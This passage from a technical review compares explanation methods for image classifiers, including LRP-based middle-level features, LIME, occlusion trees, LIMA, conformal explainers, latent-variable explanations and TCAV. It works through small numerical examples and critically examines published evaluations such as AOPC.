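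If we apply this rule to the four-pixel classifier with α = 2 and β = 1 and add up the pixel relevances within each segment, the top row receives about −2.1 and the other segment about 7.1. With α = 1 and β = 0, which ignores negative contributions, they receive about 1.4 and 3.6. Depending on the rule, the top row counts against the class, for it, or not at all, even though the image, the classifier and the segments are the same.

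Because the scores are sums, they also favour large regions. A sky of 20,000 pixels with an average relevance of 0.001 would receive 20, while a beak of 200 pixels with an average of 0.05 would receive 10. Dividing by area would rank the beak above the sky, but it would also make a tiny region with one highly relevant pixel look important.

### From large regions to their parts

The same argument applies at each level of a hierarchy, so a coarse region's relevance is the sum of its parts' relevances. In the four-pixel image, the region {3,4} has relevance 5, and its parts {3} and {4} have 3 and 2. The 2022 method picks the most relevant coarse region and then the most relevant part within it at each finer level, so it would choose {3,4} and then {3}. The group sometimes followed the two most relevant coarse regions instead of one.

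Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues had introduced the hierarchical version in 2021 in *Explanations in terms of Hierarchically organised Middle Level Features*, where they applied it to photographs of birds and cars. For a bald eagle, the most relevant coarse region was the head, and within the head the plumage and the beak mattered most. LIME can also score the coarse and the fine regions, but it needs a separate run for each set, and nothing connects the scores of the parts to the score of the whole.

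For a flamingo, the most relevant coarse region was the body, followed by the sky. Apicella and colleagues took this to mean that the sky had a high weight in the classification. It may have, since a network can learn to associate a bird with its usual background. But the sky was also a large region, and a high summed score can come from either strong evidence or weak evidence spread over many pixels.

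Going from coarse to fine can also miss important parts. Suppose one coarse region has parts with relevances 6 and −6, and another has parts with 3 and 2. The coarse scores are 0 and 5, so the procedure enters the second region, selects the part with 3, and never reaches the part with 6. Inspecting the scores at every level is safer than following only the best path because it would reveal that part.

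### LIME and Explanation-Maximization

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, estimates scores from the classifier's outputs alone. For each altered copy of the image, a list $\mathbf{z}$ records which superpixels are visible, with 1 for visible and 0 for hidden. If $f(\mathbf{x}_{\mathbf{z}})$ is the classifier's output for that copy, LIME fits its linear surrogate by minimising

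$$\sum_{\mathbf{z}} \pi(\mathbf{z}) \Big( f(\mathbf{x}_{\mathbf{z}}) - w_0 - \sum_h w_h z_h \Big)^2$$

The weight $\pi(\mathbf{z})$ is larger for copies that resemble the original. The coefficient $w_h$ is the score of superpixel $h$.

With the segments {1,2} and {3,4}, there are four possible copies. If hidden pixels become zero, the classifier's score is 5 with both segments visible, 0 with only the top row, 5 with only the bottom row, and 0 with neither. The coefficients 0 and 5 fit these scores exactly, so LIME agrees with MLFR, as expected for a linear classifier.

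However, this agreement depends on the replacement value. If LIME fills hidden pixels with the image's average brightness, which is 2, the four scores become 5, 7, 7 and 9. Both coefficients are now −2, because each row lowers the score compared with a uniform grey. The surrogate fits perfectly with either replacement value. A region's contribution therefore depends on what the region is compared with, and basic LRP implicitly compares it with zero.

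Explanation-Maximization (EM), an earlier method from the Naples group, also treats the classifier as a black box. Apicella and colleagues describe it as combining sparse dictionary learning with a variant of activation maximisation. It searches for a combination of atoms that gives the class a high probability under certain constraints, rather than dividing up the score of the given image. The selected atoms form the explanation.

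In the four-pixel example, an image built from the two atoms with values $u_1$ and $u_2$ gets the score $u_1 + 4.5u_2$. This score has no maximum, because brighter atoms always raise it, so the constraints largely determine the result. MLFR instead scores the atoms at the values they have in the image, 1.5 and 1.2. The group itself criticised EM for needing several settings that can affect its reliability.

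### Occlusion over region trees

Occlusion doesn't need a surrogate or a dictionary, but its result depends on the size of the hidden region. Hiding a small patch may have no effect by itself, while hiding a large one may combine several effects. *Reasoning with trees* (Mazini Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman, 2024) avoids choosing one size by applying occlusion to a whole hierarchy of regions.

xAiTrees builds a tree by merging neighbouring pixels into regions, and those regions into larger ones. The merging can follow the edges in the image or a map of the pixels that influence the network most. The edge version resembles the Naples approach, in which the features do not depend on the classifier, while with the influence map the regions depend partly on the classifier. The method then hides every region above a minimum size and records how the output changes.

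This produces too many scores to show at once, and a region often scores well only because it contains, or belongs to, another important region. xAiTrees therefore searches the tree for distinct peaks. Suppose that hiding a dog's head lowers the score by 4, hiding a paw lowers it by 2, and hiding the upper body, which contains both, lowers it by only 1. As we lower a threshold from 4, the head appears first, and the paw appears as a separate peak at 2. At 1 the upper body appears and connects them, so the paw, the weaker peak, is no longer separate. The paw's persistence is 2 − 1 = 1, the range of thresholds over which it was a separate peak.

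Finally, the method adds up persistence from the top of the tree to the bottom, so that small regions inherit importance from the larger ones that contain them. Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues explain this step with a photograph of a dog and its owner. Both pairs of eyes may score well on their own. If the dog's face affects the classifier's output and the owner's does not, the inherited importance ranks the dog's eyes higher. This makes the picture easier to read, but the final score is no longer the measured effect of hiding a region.

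On a VGG-16 network trained to distinguish cats from dogs, hiding the regions that xAiTrees selected changed the predicted class for up to 63% of images, compared with 7% for LIME's regions. The 63% comes from a version that used the network's gradients to form the regions, and the best edge-based version reached 51%. The test suits xAiTrees because the method also selects regions by hiding them.

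### Small sets of regions that preserve a decision

The methods above give each region a number. Two methods from 2025 instead search for a set of regions that is enough to produce the decision.

Chen and colleagues, whose comparison of SAM with superpixels came up in the previous section, call their method LIMA. It starts with no regions visible and adds the one that most improves an objective, then the next, until it has ranked them all. The objective combines four measures:

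- how closely the network's internal description of the visible regions matches the target class
- how poorly the rest of the image matches that class
- how certain the prediction is
- how much the selected regions differ from one another.

The weights are 20, 5, 0.05 and 0.01, so the two matching measures dominate. Chen and colleagues present LIMA as a black-box method. It needs no gradients, but it uses the feature vectors that the network computes before its final scores, which a service that returns only labels would not provide.

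Testing every subset of the 49 regions would take $2^{49}$ trials. LIMA instead adds one region at a time, while filling the bottom of the ranking with regions that performed poorly. This reduces the maximum number of network runs per image from 2,500 to 1,660, which takes about nine seconds on a version of CLIP. The search is not guaranteed to find the best set. Such guarantees exist for objectives with diminishing returns, where adding a region to a large set never helps more than adding it to a small one. Neural networks violate this condition because an eye and a beak together may be enough for a classification when neither is enough alone.

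LIMA's ranking of regions is easier to defend than the scores derived from it. The top region gets a fixed starting score. Each later region gets the previous region's score minus the size of the change in the two matching measures when it is added. For example, with a starting score of 1, if adding the second region changes the measures by 0.4, it scores 0.6, and if adding the third changes nothing, it also scores 0.6. We should therefore read the scores as a way to colour the ranking, not as contributions to the class score.

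In *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, Alkhatib and Lowry (2025) take scores from another method and try to control how often the selected regions preserve the prediction. They use conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses held-out examples to set a threshold so that a chosen proportion of new cases will satisfy some condition.

For each held-out image, the method finds the highest threshold at which the features scoring above it are still enough to give the original class. It then chooses one common threshold for all images. At a 95% confidence level, about 950 of 1,000 held-out images must have an individual threshold at least that high. The explanation for a new image includes every feature that scores above the common threshold. In the superpixel version, the method keeps a superpixel if it contains enough high-scoring pixels and replaces the others with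 a constant value.

The method checks explanations against the classifier's own predictions, so no one has to supply correct explanations. In principle, it could also use GMLF's relevances. But the results did not always meet the stated guarantee. With superpixels, FastSHAP scores and a 95% confidence level, the explanations preserved the class for 96.0% of images from Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, but for only 92.7% of flower images and 90.5% of pet images.

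A gap in the proof may explain this. The proof bounds how often a new image's individual threshold falls below the common one, but then assumes that if a small set of regions preserves the class, every larger set does too, which need not be true. Ten superpixels may be enough for "dog", but adding an eleventh that shows a cat may change the answer. Chen and colleagues observed such sharp drops in the network's response when they added regions, more often in images that the model had misclassified.

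The explanations also varied widely in size. With the same settings, they covered 24% of the picture on average in a dataset of ten animals and 95% in the flower dataset. An explanation that keeps nearly the whole photograph preserves the prediction but explains very little, so Alkhatib and Lowry treat size as a measure of how informative the underlying scores are.

### The dispute over model-agnostic explanations

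The Naples group sees using the actual classifier instead of a surrogate as a main advantage of its method. When LIME's results differed from their own, Apicella and colleagues suggested in 2020 that LIME might have fitted its surrogate badly, or that a linear surrogate might be unable to represent the classifier. The second possibility is realistic, since even the best-fitting surrogate in the document study by Telnoff and colleagues left much of the variation in the classifier's outputs unexplained.

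Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues give examples in which LIME highlighted a cat when the networks had predicted "dishwasher", "saltshaker" or "hamper", while occlusion over a region tree did not highlight the cat. The researchers consider LIME's result a mistake. It probably was, but a network that confuses a cat with a household object might be basing its prediction on the cat.

Chen and colleagues object that white-box methods which combine activations with gradients depend heavily on which layer the user chooses, and they consider many of these methods heuristic, without theoretical guarantees. They also criticize surrogates, arguing that averaging over random combinations of regions can hide effects that appear only when particular regions occur together.

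To illustrate the disagreement, suppose an image has two regions, each with evidence of strength 5, and the classifier's score is the larger of the two strengths. Either region alone gives a score of 5, and hiding both gives 0.

- LIME, with all four combinations weighted equally, gives each region 2.5. Its surrogate predicts 6.25 for the full image, though the true score is 5.
- Occlusion of one region at a time gives both regions 0, because the other one always makes up for the loss. A region tree would also hide them together, if they share a parent, and find an effect of 5.
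- A search for a minimal set returns one region and finds that the other adds nothing.
- LRP's answer depends on how the network computes the maximum. If $a$ and $b$ are the strengths, a network can compute $a + \max(0, b - a)$. The second term is zero here, so the first region receives 5 and the second 0. A network that computes $b + \max(0, a - b)$ has the same output for every image, but the scores are reversed.

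LRP describes how a particular network computes its output, as the Naples group wants, and the two networks do compute it differently. But a score of 0 for a region that could have produced the decision alone would mislead someone who wants to know which parts of the picture the decision depends on. Each black-box method gives both networks the same scores, but the scores differ between methods because the methods measure different things.

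The objection to surrogates therefore applies to LIME but not to all black-box methods, and a user can at least measure how well LIME's surrogate fits. Occlusion and subset search avoid the objection because they use the original classifier's outputs directly. However, a photograph with grey holes is unlike anything in the training data, so the network's response to it may be a poor guide to how it treats ordinary photographs. Some methods based on latent variables try to avoid this problem by changing a property of the image while keeping the picture realistic.

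### Explanations by latent variables

GMLF can pass relevance to the latent variables of a VAE in the same way as to atoms. The previous section's simple decoder, $(b-c, b-c, b+c, b+c)$, rebuilds the four-pixel image as (1.5, 1.5, 2.5, 2.5) when brightness $b = 2$ and contrast $c = 0.5$. For the classifier whose score is 5, brightness receives 9, contrast receives 1.25, and the residual receives −5.25. The residual is larger in magnitude than the class score because the two variables cannot describe differences within each row.

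The calculation also shows a problem with scoring latent variables by propagation. LRP divides relevance according to what each variable currently contributes, so a variable with value 0 receives none. If $c$ were 0, contrast would have no relevance, although raising it by 1 would still increase the score by 2.5. In a VAE, zero is the centre of the bell curve and usually stands for an average value. A face with average hair length could therefore get near-zero relevance for that feature even if the classifier were very sensitive to it.

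In 2022, Apicella and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, no other study had explained a classifier in terms of latent variables. They gave this as one reason their VAE version was hard to compare with existing methods. Their introduction mentions a 2020 method by Guidotti and colleagues that uses latent representations, but only to generate artificial neighbours of an image. Two other studies contradict the claim more directly.

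O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, train a VAE whose latent variables form two groups. The variables $\boldsymbol{\alpha}$ should influence the classifier's output $Y$, and the variables $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ should describe everything else. (These have nothing to do with the α and β of the LRP rule.) The training maximises

$$I(\boldsymbol{\alpha}; Y) + \lambda\, \mathcal{D}$$

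The first term is the mutual information between $\boldsymbol{\alpha}$ and $Y$, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The term $\mathcal{D}$ rewards generated images that resemble the real data, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Mutual information normally measures only association, but O'Shaughnessy and colleagues prove that it equals a measure of causal influence in their model, where the latent variables are independent of one another. They caution that the causal interpretation depends on this model.

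The explanation of a network that distinguished handwritten 3s from 8s used one variable in $\boldsymbol{\alpha}$ and seven in $\boldsymbol{\beta}$. Changing the $\boldsymbol{\alpha}$ variable altered the strokes that separate the two digits and changed the network's classification, while changing the $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ variables altered only the slant or thickness and left the classification the same. A map of superpixels could not make this distinction, because the shape and thickness of a stroke occupy the same pixels. In a second experiment, with pictures of T-shirts, dresses and coats, replacing a variable in $\boldsymbol{\alpha}$ with a random value sharply reduced the classifier's accuracy, while replacing one in $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ hardly affected it.

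In 2020, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues placed their work in an existing class of latent-variable explanation methods, citing earlier ones by Harradon and colleagues and by Goyal and colleagues.

*Explaining in Style* (Lang and colleagues, 2021) introduced StylEx, which uses StyleGAN2, a network that generates realistic images from a list of style values. An encoder finds the values for a given photograph, and training penalises the generator if the classifier's output for the rebuilt image differs from its output for the original. To explain a class, a procedure called AttFind raises and lowers each style value in many images and records the change in the class's logit. It selects the value with the largest average effect, sets aside the images where that effect was large, and repeats the search on the rest.

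For a single photograph, StylEx can list the style values that change the logit most, or combine changes until the classifier switches to another class. For a classifier of cats and dogs, the values it found corresponded to features such as eye shape, an open mouth, and pointed or dropped ears. Each style value has a score for the image, so this counts as an explanation in terms of latent variables.

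GMLF still differs from both methods in that it scores the variables by propagation, without generating altered images, and learns them without using the classifier. Learning them independently avoids the "short-circuit" that the Naples group warned about. *Explaining in Style* gives a reason for using the classifier during training. A generator trained only on retinal photographs may fail to reproduce the small signs of disease that a medical classifier relies on, and then no change to its latent variables can reveal them. In GMLF, those signs would remain in the residual, which would also receive their relevance.

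## What did the first tests on different networks and datasets show?

A relevance score is useful only if it reflects what the classifier relies on. Between 2020 and 2022, the Naples group tested whether its scores do this by comparing them with those of LIME and Explanation-Maximization (EM). It reported an advantage over LIME so large that its size needs explaining.

### The networks and images

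The group used three main combinations of network and dataset:

| Network | Images | Features | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 trained on ImageNet | STL-10, photographs in ten classes | Flat and hierarchical segments | LIME |
| Custom network with 94% test accuracy | JAFFE, facial expressions | Dictionary atoms | EM |
| VGG-16 fine-tuned on faces | Aberdeen, faces labelled male or female | Flat and hierarchical segments, VAE variables | LIME, for the segments |

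The classes of STL-10 are broad, such as bird, deer and dog, but VGG-16 classified images into the finer classes of ImageNet, so it could label a picture of a bird "hummingbird" or "indigo bunting". For JAFFE, Apicella and colleagues trained their own network in 2020 because they knew of no standard one. For the Aberdeen faces, the group fine-tuned VGG-16, continuing its training on part of the new dataset. *A general approach for Explanations in terms of Middle Level Features* (Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete, 2021) described a first version of the face experiments, which the group extended in its 2022 paper.

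The group also used VGG-16 in its 2021 workshop paper on birds and cars.

### Explanations of individual images

In 2020, Apicella and colleagues showed the three superpixels or atoms with the highest scores for each image. For "hummingbird" and "indigo bunting", their method marked parts of the bird and left out the twigs in the background. On JAFFE, it selected the open mouth and eyes for "surprise" and the smile for "happy". The researchers found EM's atoms more confused and considered their own results closer to what a person would expect from a classifier.

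An explanation can meet such expectations without being faithful. If the network had recognised the hummingbird partly by the twigs, the explanation that included them would have been better.

On the Aberdeen faces, the 2021 version concluded that the network told men from women mainly by the haircut and the face as a whole, and that the eyes or mouth did not seem decisive. The most relevant VAE variables also concerned hair. Apicella and colleagues found the explanations from the different types of features consistent with one another. This agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because all the explanations start from the same classifier and get their scores with LRP.

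Two of the examples are STL-10 pictures that VGG-16 misclassified. In one, it labelled a dog that was plainly of another breed as a poodle. The hierarchical explanation pointed to a wig on the dog's head, and the researchers concluded that the wig had probably caused the error. In the other, VGG-16 labelled a cat as a bow tie. The cat's head was near the neck of a shirt and the rest of its body was hidden, so the shape and position of the head may have caused the error.

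An explanation is useful here because it suggests a specific cause that someone can test. The wig is a plausible guess, and editing it out of the picture and running the classifier again would show whether the label "poodle" depended on it.

### The area over the perturbation curve

For a numerical comparison, the group used a deletion test that Samek, Binder and colleagues had introduced in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015). The test replaces the most relevant region of an image, then the next most relevant, and records the class score after each step. The scores form the most-relevant-first (MoRF) curve, which should fall quickly if the ranking is good. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) summarises it as an average drop:

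$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(\mathbf{x}^{(0)}) - f(\mathbf{x}^{(k)}) \right\rangle$$

Here $f$ is the class score, $\mathbf{x}^{(0)}$ is the original image, $\mathbf{x}^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements, and $L$ is the number of replacements. The angle brackets stand for the average over all test images.

Suppose an image has three regions, and removing them one at a time lowers the class score from 0.9 to 0.5, then 0.2, then 0.1. The drops from the original score are 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8, so the AOPC is 1.9/4 = 0.475. A worse ordering of the same regions might give the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1. The drops are then 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8, and the AOPC is 1.2/4 = 0.3.

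Both orders end at a score of 0.1 because all three regions have been removed by then. If the score stays between 0.9 and 0.1, the best possible order reaches 0.1 at the first step and has an AOPC of 0.6. The worst keeps the score at 0.9 until the last step and has an AOPC of 0.2. With 20 regions, the highest and lowest possible AOPC would be about 0.76 and 0.04. AOPC values are therefore hard to compare between segmentations with different numbers of regions.

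Samek, Binder and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, replacing the least relevant regions first. A good ranking should then leave the score almost unchanged until many regions have been replaced. If the second order in the example is the reverse of the first, the average gap between the two curves is 0.475 − 0.3 = 0.175. According to the 2015 paper, this gap depends on the quality of the heat map, the class score, and how well the replacement removes information without adding misleading structure.

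The original test ranked square regions of 9 × 9 pixels. The Naples group treated each middle-level feature as a region and replaced its pixels with random values from a uniform distribution. Because segments differ in size, a ranking that starts with the large ones alters more of the picture early on, whereas with equal squares every ranking alters about the same number of pixels after a given number of steps.

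### Results against LIME

In 2022, Apicella and colleagues reported these average AOPC values:

| Method | STL-10, 100 images | Aberdeen, 50 images |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.042 | 0.014 |
| Flat segments | 0.598 | 0.571 |
| Hierarchical segments | 0.732 | 0.661 |

They also listed a value of 0.595 for VAE variables with the STL-10 results, but their plots show that this test used 50 Aberdeen faces. The value would not be comparable with the others even on the same dataset, because disturbing one latent variable can change the whole face. Their ranking is better judged against the random order of latent variables that they plotted beside it.

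The advantage of hierarchical over flat segments is hard to interpret. Both versions add up the same pixel relevances under the basic LRP rule, so the hierarchy cannot give the same segment a more accurate score. Any difference would have to come from using different segments or replacing them in a different order. In the workshop test, Apicella and colleagues replaced the small parts of the most relevant coarse region before moving on to the next one. This order could remove a whole bird before any of the background. If the hierarchical version also used more regions, that would have raised the highest AOPC it could reach.

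Another result from the 2021 version better shows the value of a hierarchy. The researchers took the most relevant coarse region and replaced its finer parts one at a time. In several images, replacing one fine part lowered the class score about as much as replacing a coarse region, so the finer explanation was more specific.

The two earlier comparisons with LIME also generally favor the group's method but give less detail. In 2020, the group plotted AOPC relative to a random order of replacement, and its method did better than LIME on STL-10. In the 2021 workshop paper, the group showed curves for individual photographs of birds and cars and described its explanations as comparable to or better than LIME's in most cases.

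### The comparison with Explanation-Maximization

On JAFFE, the group's method had a higher AOPC than EM. The two methods define an atom's importance differently, which may explain part of the result. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues designed EM in *Middle-Level Features for the Explanation of Classification Systems by Sparse Dictionary Methods* (2020) to favour combinations that make the class probable, resemble the original image and use few atoms. EM treats the atom with the largest value in the chosen combination as the most important.

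An atom can therefore get a large value because it is needed to rebuild the picture. The outline of a face might rank highly for every expression, even if the classifier relies on the mouth. A deletion test would penalise this ranking, since removing the outline might barely change the score for "happy".

The choice of dictionary may also have put EM at a disadvantage on JAFFE, where the atoms came from structured sparse PCA. EM's original tests used non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), in which atoms can only add to one another, so each one looks like a part of the image. The researchers reduced 200 such atoms to 25 distinct ones by clustering, because similar atoms would have split the importance between them.

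EM had worked well on simpler images, in its designers' judgement. They had trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, to test accuracies of 98.86% on handwritten digits and 91.43% on pictures of clothes. For a handwritten 4, EM selected atoms that showed a horizontal and a vertical line. Running the search again for the class "9" also showed why the network had not chosen it. The new atoms included a line across the top, which would have closed the upper part of the 4 into a loop. LRP relevances for the class "4" do not directly show why the network rejected another class, so EM's lower AOPC on JAFFE does not make it redundant.

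### Why LIME scored so low

An AOPC of 0.042 is very low even for a bad ranking. In the example with 20 regions, the lowest possible value was about 0.04. If each region contributes a fixed amount to the score, a random order would average 0.4. An uninformative LIME ranking should therefore have scored far higher than 0.042, if the test ran until noise covered the whole picture.

The Aberdeen value is harder to judge this way because there are only two classes. The probabilities for "male" and "female" must add up to 1, even for pure noise, so the probability of the original class may remain high at the end.

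In 2020, the group suspected that LIME's surrogate had not captured the classifier's real reasons. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2024) describes one way this can happen. By default, LIME hides each superpixel with a probability of one half. With 50 superpixels, the chance that at least 40 remain visible is about 1 in 84,000, so a typical sample of 1,000 altered copies contains none that closely resemble the original. If the classifier gives almost every half-hidden copy the same low score, the surrogate has no differences to learn from, and its coefficients are all small and similar.

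Rashid and colleagues demonstrated this with a photograph of a hyena that ResNet50 classified correctly with 99.46% confidence. With 50 superpixels, LIME singled out some regions, but its explanations became more uniform as the number of superpixels rose to 200. Some of the other 150 ImageNet photographs they tested had the same problem. Varying the proportion of visible superpixels from copy to copy reduced the problem.

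This may well have affected the Naples results, but near-uniform coefficients would make LIME's ranking roughly random rather than push it to the bottom of the possible range.

A difference in how LIME and the test replace superpixels could lower LIME's score further. By default, LIME fills a hidden superpixel with its average colour, whereas the Naples test used noise. A patch of clear blue sky looks almost the same after LIME fills it, so it gets a coefficient near zero. But noise in the same patch could disturb the classifier considerably. LIME would then rank the sky low, even though replacing it early would have improved the AOPC.

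Region size also gives the group's method an advantage. Summing LRP relevances favours large segments, and replacing a large segment with noise damages more of the image. LIME doesn't sum over area, so it has no such built-in preference. Ranking the segments by area alone would show how much of the advantage comes from size.

The number of steps could matter too. If the test covered only the first few replacements, LIME could score close to zero by starting with small regions, while a ranking that started with large ones could already have lowered the class score. An error in the procedure, such as sorting LIME's coefficients in the wrong direction, could also produce very low values. The reverse test from 2015, which replaces the supposedly least relevant regions first, would reveal such a sorting error because the class score would fall faster in that order.

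Poor segmentation is a less likely cause. *Beyond Pixels* emphasises that the quality of LIME's explanations depends on the segments it receives, but the Naples group gave LIME the same segments as its own method in the workshop test and in the 2022 paper's curves for individual images.

The workshop results also suggest that LIME can explain VGG-16, since its curves for that network were often comparable to the group's when the methods shared segments. Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues found LIME weak in a different deletion test on VGG-16, so it is credible that LIME did worse in the 2022 test, but the size of the gap probably depends a good deal on that test's procedure.

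### A wide gap described as comparable performance

Despite these values, the conclusion of the 2022 paper describes the method's performance as "comparable" to LIME's. The group kept this sentence from the 2021 version, which compared the methods on individual images, after adding the averages, and this may explain the discrepancy. The 2020 paper is similarly inconsistent. Its results section states that the method outperforms LIME, but its conclusion calls the AOPC results comparable to those of other methods.

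The average AOPC scores of 0.598 and 0.042 are too far apart to be called "comparable", but they are not good evidence that one set of explanations is fourteen times better. AOPC has no natural unit of quality, and a ratio becomes very large when one value is close to zero.

### Limits of the experiments

The tests used several datasets but only one large architecture, VGG-16. It classified the photographs of animals, cars and faces, and was fine-tuned for the Aberdeen set. The tests on the custom JAFFE network used a different kind of feature, so the results do not show how well the same features work across different large architectures.

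The samples were also small. If each image's AOPC lies between 0 and 1, the standard error of an average over 50 images is at most about 0.07. The gap of more than 0.5 between flat segments and LIME is therefore too large to be due to chance. The gap of 0.09 between hierarchical and flat segments on the Aberdeen faces could more easily be due to chance, although testing both on the same images would make the comparison more precise.

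The comparison also used only noise to replace regions, which may have affected the result. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) restates AOPC as a score for a single image, with the distribution of replacement values in the formula, so the same ranking can have a different AOPC with noise than with grey or a blurred copy of the region. Repeating the comparison with LIME's default fill would have shown whether the group's advantage depended on noise.

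The researchers chose which examples to display and judged for themselves whether the marked parts made sense. The wig and bow tie examples show that the method can suggest useful explanations of errors, but not how often it does.

The experiments had no human participants. This is a serious omission because the group argues that middle-level features reduce the reader's "interpretive burden", and AOPC measures only the classifier's response. Altering a segment can sharply lower the class score even if the segment means nothing to a person. In the EM paper, Apicella and colleagues acknowledged that there was no standard criterion for whether people can understand an atom, and they relied on their own reading of the pictures.

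## How can a network be tested for a concept given by example images?

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which starts from a concept the user has in mind. The Naples methods instead extract features first and leave people to work out what each one means. With TCAV, someone who suspects that a network recognises zebras by their stripes collects pictures of stripes and measures how the "zebra" logit responds to that concept. The pictures need not come from the classifier's training data, and "striped" need not be one of its classes.

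### From example images to a score

The method has five steps:

1. Collect images that show the concept and a set of random images. For some concepts, Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures from a search engine.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at a chosen layer $l$.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector (CAV), $\mathbf{v}$, is the direction perpendicular to its boundary, pointing towards the concept images and scaled to length 1.
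4. For each image of class $k$, compute how fast the logit changes when the activations move slightly in this direction.
5. Report the share of images for which the logit rises.

If $f_l(\mathbf{x})$ stands for the activations of image $\mathbf{x}$, and $h_{l,k}$ for the rest of the network, which turns them into the logit of class $k$, then step 4 computes the directional derivative

$$S_k(\mathbf{x}) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}\big(f_l(\mathbf{x}) + \epsilon \mathbf{v}\big) - h_{l,k}\big(f_l(\mathbf{x})\big)}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}\big(f_l(\mathbf{x})\big) \cdot \mathbf{v}$$

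and step 5 computes the TCAV score over the set $X_k$ of images from the class:

$$\text{TCAV}_k = \frac{\big|\{\mathbf{x} \in X_k : S_k(\mathbf{x}) > 0\}\big|}{|X_k|}$$

Suppose a layer has two neurons. Their activations are scattered evenly around (4, 5) for striped pictures and around (1, 1) for random pictures. The best boundary is perpendicular to the line between the two centres, so the CAV points along (3, 4). Dividing by its length, 5, gives $\mathbf{v} = (0.6, 0.8)$.

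Suppose the rest of the network computes the zebra logit as $2a_1 - 3\max(0, a_2 - 4)$. For an image with $a_2$ below 4, the gradient is (2, 0) and the sensitivity is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. Above 4, the gradient is (2, −3) and the sensitivity is 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = −1.2. If three of four zebra photographs have $a_2$ below 4, the TCAV score is 0.75.

The score can differ between images only if the rest of the network is non-linear. In the last layers of some networks, only an average over positions and one linear step remain, so the gradient has the same direction for every image. Each run then gives a score of exactly 0 or 1, as happened in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026).

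### Testing against random directions

Any two sets of images yield a CAV, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore trained the CAV many times, typically 500, with a new random set each time. They used a t-test to check whether the average score differed from 0.5, which indicates no consistent influence. The test removed a misleadingly high score for the concept "dotted" for zebras at one layer of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier.

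The melanoma audit used a different comparison. It ran each concept 20 times and also trained 20 CAVs to separate one random set from other random sets. Welch's t-test then compared the two groups of scores:

$$t = \frac{\bar{T}_C - \bar{T}_0}{\sqrt{s_C^2/n_C + s_0^2/n_0}}$$

Here $\bar{T}$ is a group's average score, $s^2$ is the variance of its scores, and $n$ is its number of runs. $C$ marks the concept's group and 0 marks the group of random directions.

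The choice of test matters when there are few runs. Suppose five runs for "striped" give scores of 0.70, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.80, while five random directions give 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Comparing the concept scores with a fixed value of 0.5 gives $t$ ≈ 16, which is clearly significant, but comparing them with the random directions' scores gives only $t$ ≈ 1.8, which is not. With 20 runs in each group and the same variances, the second comparison would give $t$ ≈ 3.5, which is significant. With 500 runs, even an average of 0.52 could be significant, so the size of the effect needs reporting along with its significance.

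*On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) proved that a CAV's variance falls roughly in proportion to 1/$N$, where $N$ is the number of random images. The TCAV score may still be unstable, because it depends only on the sign of each image's sensitivity. In the two-neuron example, a class with the gradient (4, −3) for every image would have a sensitivity of 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. A tiny change in the CAV could then move the score from 0 to 1. Averaging the scores of several runs reduces this variation.

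A significant score doesn't prove that the CAV stands for the concept in its label. Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" CAV, and the top three showed pinstripes, perhaps because the example pictures contained suits. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of mixture entanglement. If most of the striped examples are also red, the CAV may point towards both properties, in which case its score will include the effect of red. The paper also shows that a CAV can depend on where the concept appears in the example images, so that it stands for "stripes on the right". It recommends comparing the CAVs of related concepts, checking for an effect of position, and computing CAVs at several layers.

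A relative CAV can reduce entanglement. Kim and colleagues trained one by separating striped images from dotted and meshed images instead of from random ones. Features that the textures share then no longer help the linear classifier separate them.

### What TCAV found in trained networks

Kim and colleagues tested two ImageNet classifiers. Some results matched expectations, such as the importance of red for fire engines, but others revealed biases. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and "arms" mattered more for "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tested, presumably because people often hold dumbbells in photographs.

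In another test, the network graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. For mild cases, TCAV gave a high score to a type of aneurysm that is typical of a more severe grade. The network often graded mild cases as moderate, and the score suggested a plausible cause of this error.

"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" checks TCAV against a known answer, using four networks trained on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the image. The captions were always right in one training set, while in the others some or all of the captions could be random words. A network that relied on the captions would be less accurate on pictures without them. For cabs, accuracy without captions stayed high, and TCAV scored the picture above the caption in all four networks. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions and the picture's TCAV score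 both rose as the training captions became less reliable.

### Concepts from image segments

A user has to think of a concept before TCAV can test it, and few people would think of testing whether a network recognises basketball by the players' shirts. Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, replaced the hand-picked examples with pieces of the class's own images. Their method, ACE, works as follows:

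1. Divide 50 photographs of a class into 15, 50 and 80 superpixels each, to capture whole objects, parts and textures. This gives up to 7,250 segments.
2. Enlarge each segment to the network's input size, run it through the network, and record its activations at a late layer.
3. Group the activations into 25 clusters with k-means, the procedure that SLIC applies to pixels.
4. Keep the 40 segments closest to each centre, and discard clusters that are small or come from only a few photographs.
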